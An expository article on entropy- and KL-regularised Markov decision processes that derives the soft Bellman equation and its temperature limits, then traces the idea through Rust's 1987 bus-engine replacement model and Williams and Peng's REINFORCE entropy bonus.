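# Entropy-regularised Markov decision processes and soft value functions, from Williams and Peng and Ziebart to language-model fine-tuning

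## Markov decision processes and the soft Bellman equation

An entropy-regularised Markov decision process is a mathematical model of sequential choice in which a decision-maker is rewarded both for what its actions achieve and for choosing them randomly. In a close variant, the decision-maker is instead penalised for departing from a fixed way of behaving. In both cases, a smooth function replaces the maximum that normally defines the value of a situation, and the best way to behave becomes a probability distribution with an explicit formula. Economists use the model to infer preferences from records of choices. Roboticists use it to infer goals from demonstrations and to train controllers. Developers of language models use the penalised variant when they fine-tune a model against a reward.

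*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) traces the study of the problem without the extra term to Richard Bellman in 1957 and Ronald Howard in 1960, and cites six derivations of an entropy-regularised counterpart published between 1996 and 2016. Researchers added the term to explore safely, to account for risk in control, or to model imperfect decision-makers. The weight on the term, which physicists would call a temperature, is written $\tau$ here; papers also write it as $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or $\beta$, or use its inverse $\eta$.

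### States, policies and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent, or decision-maker, observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For now, every state has the same finite set of $|A|$ actions.

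A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away weighted by $\gamma^t$. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so if no reward exceeds 1 then no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The value functions $V$ and $Q$ are expected returns, from a state and from a state together with a first action:

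$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the highest values that any policy can reach. Bellman's observation was that an optimal plan must continue optimally from wherever its first step leads. The optimal values therefore satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

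$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

An agent that knows $Q^*$ acts optimally by taking, in each state, any action with the highest $Q^*$.

The maximum causes problems when actions are tied or nearly tied in value. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that a typical MDP has many optimal policies, which have the same expected return but may differ in everything else, including the states they lead to, the actions they use and how widely their returns vary. Knowing that a policy is optimal is therefore little help in predicting how it behaves. When two actions are equally good or nearly so, a very small change in a reward can also change which one is optimal, so the optimal policy is not a continuous function of the reward. Adding an entropy term solves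 both problems but changes the definition of optimality.

### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a probability distribution $p$ over actions is

$$H(p)=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a,$$

with natural logarithms throughout. The quantity $-\log p_a$ is large for improbable actions, and one can read it as the surprise at seeing $a$; entropy is the average surprise. It is 0 when one action is certain and reaches its greatest value, $\log|A|$, when all actions are equally likely. For two actions that maximum is $\log 2 = 0.693$.

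The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $p$ from a second distribution $q$ is the average, under $p$, of the log-ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ coincide. It is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an action that has zero probability under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes it, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If $q$ is uniform, every $q_a$ equals $1/|A|$ and the definition reduces to $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\log|A|-H(p)$, which explains most of the difference between the two versions of the theory.

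The entropy here is that of the agent's choice of action in each state it reaches. Spreading out the visited states themselves is a different problem. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) shows that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories reduces to Bellman-type equations like those below, whereas maximising the entropy of the distribution of visited states does not.

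### A single decision

Suppose there is one state and no future. Action $a$ is worth $x_a$, and the agent picks probabilities $p_a$ to maximise expected worth plus $\tau$ times entropy:

$$F(p)=\sum_a p_a x_a+\tau H(p).$$

The probabilities have to sum to 1, so introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $p_a$ to zero:

$$x_a-\tau\log p_a-\tau-\mu=0.$$

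Solving for $p_a$ gives $\exp(x_a/\tau)$ times a factor that is the same for every action, and the constraint fixes the factor:

$$p^*_a=\frac{\exp(x_a/\tau)}{\sum_b\exp(x_b/\tau)}.$$

These are the softmax probabilities, and they are the only maximum because $F$ is strictly concave. The maximum cannot lie on the boundary, where some action has probability zero, because the slope of the entropy is infinite there, so moving a little probability onto the missing action always increases $F$.

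For the value of the maximum, take logarithms of the softmax formula and rearrange:

$$x_a-\tau\log p^*_a=\tau\log\sum_b\exp(x_b/\tau)\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $a$. At the optimum, then, worth plus $\tau$ times surprise is the same for every action: a poor action makes up in rarity exactly what it lacks in worth. Averaging the left-hand side over $p^*$ gives $F(p^*)$, and so

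$$\max_p\Big\{\sum_a p_a x_a+\tau H(p)\Big\}=\tau\log\sum_a\exp(x_a/\tau).$$

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, does this calculation with $\tau = 1$. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity and call it the Gibbs variational principle, its name in statistical physics. The function on the right-hand side is the log-sum-exp.

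Log-sum-exp is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. The sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term and at most $|A|$ times that term, which gives

$$\max_a x_a\;\le\;\tau\log\sum_a\exp(x_a/\tau)\;\le\;\max_a x_a+\tau\log|A|.$$

The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to $x_a$ is the softmax probability $p^*_a$. Adding a constant $c$ to every $x_a$ adds $c$ to the log-sum-exp but does not change the softmax probabilities, since $\exp(c/\tau)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The probabilities depend only on the ratios $x_a/\tau$, so doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as halving the temperature. A value of $\tau$ can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

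For two actions with rewards 1 and 0 at $\tau=1$, the softmax probabilities are $e/(e+1)=0.731$ and $0.269$, and the log-sum-exp is $\log(e+1)=1.313$. This equals the expected reward, $0.731$, plus the entropy of the distribution, $0.582$. Compared with always choosing the better action, the softmax policy gives up $0.269$ in expected reward but gains $0.582$ in entropy, which raises the regularised objective from $1$ to $1.313$.

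At $\tau=0.1$, the action worth 0 has probability $0.000045$, about one choice in 22,000, and the log-sum-exp is $1.000005$. Cutting the temperature tenfold has made a noisy choice deterministic for practical purposes, because the odds in favour of the better action are $e^{1/\tau}$, which is $2.7$ to 1 at $\tau=1$ and 22,026 to 1 at $\tau=0.1$.

### Soft value functions

With many steps the agent collects the entropy term at every state along the way. For any policy $\pi$, optimal or not, the soft value functions are the expected sums that result. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, write them in the form

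$$V^\pi_\tau(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\tau\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi_\tau(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi_\tau(s')\big].$$

This amounts to replacing the reward by $r-\tau\log\pi$, a reward that depends on the policy itself. Soft $Q$ leaves out the entropy of the first choice, because it takes the first action as given; the entropy of every later choice is in it. The two functions are related by

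$$V^\pi_\tau(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi_\tau(s,a)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)).$$

Now let $V^*_\tau$ and $Q^*_\tau$ be the best soft values that any policy can reach. Suppose the agent stands in state $s$ and already knows $V^*_\tau(s')$ for every state it might enter next. Taking action $a$ is then worth $Q^*_\tau(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*_\tau(s')]$, and how the agent randomises in $s$ affects nothing else except its entropy in $s$. It faces the single decision solved above, with $x_a=Q^*_\tau(s,a)$. The solution carries over line by line:

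$$V^*_\tau(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q^*_\tau(s,a)/\tau\big),\qquad \pi^*_\tau(a\mid s)=\exp\Big(\frac{Q^*_\tau(s,a)-V^*_\tau(s)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Substituting the expression for $V^*_\tau$ into the definition of $Q^*_\tau$ gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q^*_\tau(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\tau\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^*_\tau(s',a')/\tau\big)\Big].$$

The soft Bellman equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. The difference $Q^*_\tau(s,a)-V^*_\tau(s)$ is the soft advantage of an action, and by the formula for the policy, it equals $\tau\log\pi^*_\tau(a\mid s)$. Soft advantages are therefore never positive, and anyone who can see an optimal agent's action probabilities can compute its soft advantages from them, whereas an ordinary optimal policy shows only which actions are best.

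The derivation assumed that best values exist and that solving each state separately yields a policy that is best overall. Both need an argument. Take any solution of the soft Bellman equation, let $\pi^*_\tau$ be the softmax policy built from it, and compare it with an arbitrary policy $\pi$. Since $Q^*_\tau=V^*_\tau+\tau\log\pi^*_\tau$, averaging $Q^*_\tau-\tau\log\pi$ over $\pi$ in state $s$ gives $V^*_\tau(s)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\tau)(s)$. So in each state $\pi$ falls short of the best by $\tau$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*_\tau$, plus whatever shortfall it inherits from the next state. Adding up these shortfalls along the path that $\pi$ generates gives

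$$V^*_\tau(s)-V^\pi_\tau(s)=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*_\tau(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so no policy does better than $\pi^*_\tau$. It is zero only if $\pi$ agrees with $\pi^*_\tau$ in every state that $\pi$ can reach, so $\pi^*_\tau$ is the only optimum. Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues (2023) prove a more general identity in *A Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow for Entropy-Regularised Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*. It compares any two policies and covers continuous states and actions. They use costs instead of rewards, which reverses the signs.

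### Why the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution

We still have to show that the soft Bellman equation has a solution and explain how to find it. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the operator that takes a function $Q$ and returns the right-hand side of the equation evaluated at $Q$. A solution is a function that $\mathcal{T}$ leaves unchanged. The obvious way to find one is soft value iteration, which starts from any bounded guess $Q_0$ and applies $\mathcal{T}$ repeatedly.

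Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be two guesses, and let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between them over all states and actions. Then $Q_1\le Q_2+\Delta$ everywhere. Log-sum-exp increases in each of its arguments, and adding $\Delta$ to all of them adds $\Delta$ to the result, so in any next state

$$\tau\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q_1(s',a')/\tau\big)\;\le\;\tau\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q_2(s',a')/\tau\big)+\Delta.$$

The same holds with the two guesses exchanged, so the log-sum-exps differ by at most $\Delta$. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, the rewards cancel, and multiplying by $\gamma$ leaves

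$$\max_{s,a}\big|\mathcal{T}Q_1(s,a)-\mathcal{T}Q_2(s,a)\big|\;\le\;\gamma\,\Delta.$$

Such an operation is a $\gamma$-contraction, so Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one bounded solution. Soft value iteration converges to it from any starting point, and after $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. Kang gives this proof for $\tau=1$, and *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) has a version for any temperature. The rate is $\gamma$ for every $\tau$, as it is for the ordinary Bellman equation. The argument used only two properties of log-sum-exp: it is increasing, and adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the output. The maximum also has both properties, but some other smooth substitutes for it do not.

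In a repeated version of the two-action example, the agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 at every step forever, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=1$. Starting from zero, successive iterations give the state values $1.313$, $2.495$, $3.559$ and so on, each equal to $1.313$ plus $0.9$ times the previous value, and these converge to $1.313/(1-0.9)=13.13$. After 44 iterations, the error is below one per cent of its initial size. The action probabilities are $0.731$ and $0.269$ from the first iteration onwards, because the future adds the same amount to the value of both actions, which doesn't change the softmax.

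The proof extends to fixed policies and continuous actions, but as it stands it relies on discounting. *StaQ* (2025) records that the operation for finding a fixed policy's soft values is also a $\gamma$-contraction with a unique solution. For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum, and *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) obtains the contraction and the uniqueness of the optimal policy in that form. With $\gamma=1$, however, the gap need not shrink at all. Neu and colleagues treat agents that maximise average reward per step, for which the soft values are unique only up to a constant. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) restores a strict contraction in that setting by imposing a minorisation condition. Roughly, such a condition requires every state and action to lead to some common set of next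 states with at least a fixed probability, so that the influence of the starting state fades over time.

### Charging for departure from a reference policy

In the second version of the theory the agent has a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and pays $\tau$ times the KL divergence from it in every state it visits. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve the single decision without any calculus. Define the tilted distribution

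$$p^*_a=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\exp(x_a/\tau)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\exp(x_b/\tau),$$

which is the reference multiplied by the exponentiated worth of each action and rescaled to sum to 1. Now write out the KL divergence of an arbitrary $p$ from $p^*$. The logarithm of $p^*_a$ splits into $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)+x_a/\tau-\log Z$, and after multiplying by $\tau$ and rearranging one has

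$$\sum_a p_a x_a-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tau\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The agent seeks to maximise the left-hand side. On the right, only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero exactly when $p=p^*$. The tilted distribution $p^*$ is therefore the unique optimum, with value $\tau\log Z$. Any other $p$ falls short of this value by $\tau$ times its divergence from $p^*$.

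Repeating the step from one decision to many gives soft values in which $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}$ replaces $\tau H$, and a soft Bellman equation with the reference probabilities inside the sum:

$$Q^*_\tau(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\tau\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a'\mid s')\exp\big(Q^*_\tau(s',a')/\tau\big)\Big].$$

The weighted log-sum-exp is still increasing, and adding a constant to every input still adds that constant to the output, so the contraction proof applies unchanged. As before, soft $Q$ omits the regularisation term for the first state because, as Schulman and colleagues explain, that term depends on the policy in that state and not on the action already taken there.

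To see how the reference affects the solution, suppose the two actions are again worth 1 and 0, and the reference assigns the better one probability $0.1$. At $\tau=1$, the tilted distribution raises that probability to $0.232$, and the value is $0.159$. At $\tau=0.1$, the probability is $0.9996$ and the value is $0.770$. Even then, moving almost all the probability to an action that is unlikely under the reference incurs a penalty of about $0.23$, which is $\tau \log 10$.

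Expanding the KL term shows that a KL-regularised problem is an entropy-regularised problem with $\tau\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$ added to the reward for each action. When the reference is uniform, this addition is $-\tau\log|A|$ for every action in every state, so it does not change the optimal policy. It lowers $V$ by $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$ and $Q$ by $\gamma$ times that amount. For a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at $\tau=1$, the value is $1.313$ with the entropy reward and $1.313-0.693=0.620$ with the KL penalty, and the action probabilities are $0.731$ and $0.269$ in both cases.

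| $\tau$ | Probability of the action worth 1 | $\tau\,\times$ entropy | Value, entropy version | Value, KL to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 6.919 | 7.444 | 0.513 |

The constant matters when the agent can influence the number of steps. In *Will it Blend?* (2018), van Niekerk, James and colleagues describe an undiscounted problem with one state and two actions, each with a reward of $-1$. Going right ends the process, while going left returns the agent to the same state. They use it to show that with a KL penalty and a uniform reference, the optimal policy must be random, even though going left achieves nothing. Solving the soft Bellman equation exactly gives a probability of $\tfrac12 e^{-1/\tau}$ for going left. At $\tau=1$ this is 18 per cent, and the policy's value is $-1.490$, compared with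 $-1.693$ for always going right.

Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy reward doubles the probability of going left to $e^{-1/\tau}$. The agent now goes left 37 per cent of the time at $\tau=1$ and 90 per cent of the time at $\tau=10$, where the KL version gives 45 per cent. The two versions differ by $\tau\log 2$ per step, and the entropy version adds this amount for every step before the episode ends, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. Papers commonly describe an entropy reward and a KL penalty against a uniform reference as equivalent up to a constant. This is true of the reward at each step, but the optimal policies are the same only if no policy can change the number of steps over which the constant accrues. The equivalence also fails where the number of available actions varies from state to state.

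With continuous actions, the KL version is safer than the entropy version. The entropy of a probability density can be negative, has no upper limit if the action space is unbounded, and changes with the units used to measure actions. KL divergence has none of these problems. Kerimkulov and colleagues use a KL penalty against a fixed reference measure and obtain a unique optimal policy for bounded costs, without assuming that costs or transitions vary continuously with the action.

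### Low and high temperatures

As $\tau$ falls to zero, the log-sum-exp tends to the maximum and the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one. As the table shows, the entropy version approaches the ordinary optimum from above because entropy can only add to the value, while the KL version approaches it from below because the KL penalty can only subtract. For the KL version, van Niekerk and colleagues prove that soft $Q$ rises monotonically as the temperature falls.

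As the temperature goes to zero, the regularised value can stay below the true optimum if the reference rules out some actions. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives an action zero probability, the penalty for taking it is infinite at every positive temperature, so the limit is the best value attainable with the actions that the reference allows. Jhaveri and colleagues give an example in which the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, the reference is uniform, and only the action $\tfrac12$ earns a reward, of 1. The true optimum is 1, but the regularised value is 0 at every positive temperature because the uniform reference gives that single action probability zero. This problem does not arise when there are finitely many actions and the reference gives each of them positive probability.

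Belomestny and colleagues remark that as the temperature $\tau$ vanishes, the softmax policy approximates a uniform distribution over the best actions. This is correct for a single decision with exact ties, but it can fail over several steps. For example, an agent may have to choose between two doors, neither of which gives a reward. Behind the first are two actions that each give a reward of 1, and behind the second are two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0. After that, everything is the same. The doors have equal value in the ordinary problem, but in the soft problem the first is worth more by about $\gamma\tau\log 2$, because the agent can randomise behind it without losing reward. This advantage shrinks with $\tau$, but the softmax divides it by $\tau$, so the odds of choosing the first door tend to $2^\gamma$ to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent chooses it about 65 per cent of the time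 as the temperature approaches zero.

Jhaveri and colleagues prove for finite MDPs in general that, if some optimal policy has a finite total KL penalty, the regularised policies converge to the one optimal policy with the smallest such penalty. For a uniform reference, this is the optimal policy with the most discounted entropy over the whole trajectory, which does not necessarily give tied actions equal probability in each state. To make those probabilities equal, they propose computing soft $Q$ at a temperature $\sigma$ that falls to zero faster than the softmax temperature $\tau$. In the example, the odds on the first door become $2^{\gamma\sigma/\tau}$, which tends to 1.

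As $\tau$ goes to infinity, rewards stop affecting the optimal policy. Under the KL version, the optimal policy tends to the reference and the soft value tends to the reference's expected return. The last column of the table is approaching this limit, which is $0.5$, the average of 1 and 0. Under the entropy version, the values grow without limit, but dividing them by $\tau$ gives a finite limit. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves, for deterministic transitions, that soft $Q$ divided by the temperature converges to the value of future entropy alone. If every state offers the same number of actions, the policy that maximises future entropy chooses uniformly. Otherwise, it gives more probability to actions that lead towards states with many options.

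Between these extremes one wants to know how far a given temperature moves the answer. The simplest bound takes two lines. For any fixed policy the entropy version adds $\tau$ times the discounted sum of its entropies, which lies between 0 and $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. Taking the best policy on each side gives

$$V^*(s)\;\le\;V^*_\tau(s)\;\le\;V^*(s)+\frac{\tau\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the repeated two-action example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=1$, the ordinary optimal value is $10$, the soft value is $13.13$, and the upper bound on the soft value is $16.93$.

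When scored on the original rewards, the optimal policy for the soft problem also falls short of $V^*$ by at most the same quantity, $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$, as Cen and colleagues show with a similar chain of inequalities. The bound's usefulness depends heavily on the horizon. With four actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, returns can reach 100. A temperature of $0.01$ then limits the loss to $1.39$, but a temperature of 1 gives a bound of 139, which exceeds the largest possible return and so guarantees nothing. To get within $\epsilon$ of the true optimum, Cen and colleagues suggest $\tau=(1-\gamma)\epsilon/(4\log|A|)$, provided the agent solves the soft problem to within $\epsilon/2$. In this example, $\epsilon=1$ gives a temperature of about $0.0018$.

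*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives a bound for the KL version that depends on the reference policy. Let $\pi^*$ be any policy that is optimal for the original rewards. The regularised optimum does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the regularised objective, and removing its KL penalty can only raise its score, so its loss of original reward is at most the total KL penalty for $\pi^*$. The loss is therefore small even at a fairly high temperature if the reference is already close to some optimal policy. With a uniform reference, the penalty is at most $\tau\log|A|$ per step, which gives the earlier bound. Both bounds shrink only in proportion to $\tau$, but the true loss at low temperatures is usually far smaller. For a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at $\tau=0.1$, the loss is $0.000045$ and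 the bound is $0.069$. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss in finite MDPs falls exponentially in $1/\tau$.

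## Two early sources: random utility in 1987 and the entropy bonus in 1991

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, derived the soft Bellman equation without assuming that the agent values randomness. In his model, the agent always takes its best action, but an outside observer can see only part of the reasons for it.

The agent was Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he decided whether to replace each bus's engine or keep it running with ordinary maintenance. Replacement is expensive, but running costs and the risk of a breakdown rise with mileage. If mileage were all that mattered, the ordinary Bellman equation would give a single threshold mileage for replacing every engine. Zurcher's records show replacements at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, which no single threshold can explain.

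Economists usually dealt with such a mismatch by adding a random error to the predicted choice. Rust called this "internally inconsistent", because the agent optimises in the theory but departs from the optimum at random in the statistical model. The 1987 model instead gives each action $a$ a shock $\varepsilon_a$ that Zurcher observes and the statistician does not, so the payoff is $r(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$. For example, a driver might report that the bus is running well, which favours keeping the engine, or the workshop might be full, which counts against replacing it. Zurcher maximises exactly, but his choices look random to anyone who sees only the mileage.

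### From private shocks to log-sum-exp

The derivation needs two assumptions about the shocks. The first is conditional independence, which means that today's shocks affect future mileage and future shocks only through the action taken. The value of the future after each action therefore doesn't depend on today's shocks, and the agent picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$. The second is that the shocks are independent across actions and follow a Gumbel (type 1 extreme value) distribution, for which $\Pr(\varepsilon_a\le z)=\exp(-e^{-z/\tau})$. Its mean is $\tau$ times Euler's constant, or about $0.577\,\tau$.

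The maximum lies below $z$ only if every term does, so the probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_a\{Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a\}\le z\Big)=\prod_a\exp\big(-e^{-(z-Q(s,a))/\tau}\big)=\exp\big(-e^{-(z-L)/\tau}\big),\qquad L=\tau\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

This is the same Gumbel distribution moved up by $L$. The expected maximum is therefore the log-sum-exp plus $0.577\,\tau$.

The choice probabilities follow from differentiating the expected maximum. Raising $Q(s,a)$ very slightly raises the maximum by the same amount if $a$ is the best action, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. So the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses $a$. For the log-sum-exp, this derivative is the softmax probability.

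Subtracting $0.577\,\tau$ from every shock gives the shocks a mean of zero and removes the constant. The value of a state, averaged over shocks the agent has not yet seen, is then $V(s)=L$. Substituting this into $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$ gives the soft Bellman equation, which Rust writes with $\tau=1$. Leaving the constant in raises every soft $Q$ by the same amount, so the choices do not change, as Kang notes.

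The objective contains no entropy term, but entropy appears in the average shock of the chosen action. Because the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the winning total $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon_a$ has the same distribution whichever action wins. Its mean is $V(s)$, so the mean shock of a chosen action is $V(s)-Q(s,a)=-\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 at $\tau=1$, the shock averages $0.313$ when the agent chooses the better action and $1.313$ when it chooses the worse one, because the worse action needs a larger shock to win. Weighted by how often the agent chooses each action, the average is $0.582$, which is the entropy of the choice.

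### What the bus records showed

To estimate Zurcher's costs, Rust devised the nested fixed-point algorithm, which has two loops. Given trial values for the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and converts the soft $Q$ values into a probability of replacement at each mileage. The outer loop computes the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions under those trial values and adjusts the values to increase it. With mileage divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles, an IBM PC solved the inner problem in about a minute.

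The records covered 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, and the estimates use the 104 newest, with 8,156 monthly observations. Rust could estimate only the ratio of rewards to temperature from the choices, so he fixed $\tau$ at 1 and obtained a replacement cost of 11.73 for the buses built from 1979 onwards. The company's actual cost was \$9,499, so one unit, and hence the temperature, is worth about \$810. At that rate, Rust reports that monthly running costs rose by \$3.75 for every 5,000 miles (the published coefficients give \$3.91), compared with \$1.70 for buses built in 1975. That would explain why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more.

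Rust also rejected the hypothesis that Zurcher ignored the future, by comparing a monthly discount factor of $0.9999$ with one of 0. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found an error in how the original code rounded mileage in the months when engines were replaced. Correcting it hardly changed the result, giving p-values of $0.0003$ for all the buses together and $0.052$ for the 1975 buses alone. The rejection depends on restricting how running costs may vary with mileage. The far-sighted model fits clearly better if the cost function is linear or a square root, but its advantage disappears with a cubic, and when Rust allowed any cost function, the two models fitted equally well. The better argument against short-sightedness is that, with linear costs, the short-sighted model needs running costs to rise about 27 times as steeply, in the model's units, as the far-sighted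 model does.

The conditional independence assumption did worse when tested. It implies that last month's decision does not help to predict this month's once the mileage is known. Last month's decision did help for the newer buses ($p=0.004$), though not detectably for the 1975 ones ($p=0.15$). Rust suspected lasting differences between individual buses. A model of an agent with a taste for randomness would fail the same test on these data, because its action probabilities also depend only on the current state.

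### Two readings of the same choices

Kang proves that the shock model and the entropy model, at the same temperature and with mean-zero shocks, have the same soft $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour, and concludes that they are "statistically indistinguishable". In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) show that, when rewards are linear in known features, the nested fixed-point estimator is also equivalent to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which arose independently in machine learning. The equivalence is specific to Gumbel shocks; normally distributed shocks, for instance, give neither softmax probabilities nor a closed-form value.

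The two models differ in what the agent gains from its choices. In the shock model, $\tau H(\pi)$ is a real benefit that the observer cannot see, such as the money Zurcher saved by waiting for a free service bay. In the entropy model, the agent likes randomising for its own sake. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that people do. They also mention a justification from Matějka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information about the options. That model covers one-off choices and would need to be extended to sequences.

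An intervention can distinguish between interpretations that fit the same observed choices. Suppose a machine takes over from the agent that chooses between rewards of 1 and 0 at $\tau=1$, and draws each action with the agent's own probabilities. The pattern of choices does not change. If the agent had private reasons for its choices, the machine ignores them and the agent's welfare falls from $1.313$ to $0.731$. If the agent merely liked variety, its welfare stays at $1.313$. An analyst who regards the worse choices as mistakes would put welfare at $0.731$ both before and after the machine takes over. Only this analyst would recommend always imposing the better action.

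| Who chooses | Welfare with hidden shocks | Welfare with a taste for randomness | Welfare if worse choices are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1.313 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| A machine with the same probabilities | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| A rule imposing the better action | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So a soft value estimated from behaviour is not yet a measure of anyone's welfare. Rawat and Rust split soft $Q$ into a part from the observed rewards and a part from the shocks, which at least shows how much of the total depends on how one interprets the shocks.

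### REINFORCE and its entropy term

Entropy entered reinforcement learning as a way to stop searches from converging too early. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used neural networks to search for the maxima of several functions from D. H. Ackley's 1987 dissertation. The tasks are "non-associative", meaning that the network receives no input and so has no states to tell apart. Its units emit 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable weights. The resulting string $y$ is a candidate solution, and the function's value at $y$ is the reward $r(y)$. The network then adjusts its weights and generates another string.

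The learning rule is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in general form. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ emits $y$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of the expected reward is itself an expectation:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)]=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

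A single guess therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, with no knowledge of the function beyond its value at that guess. REINFORCE changes the weights by $\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and $b$ is a baseline, typically a running average of past rewards. The baseline introduces no bias because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero. A unit that emitted 1 just before a reward above the baseline becomes more likely to emit 1 again.

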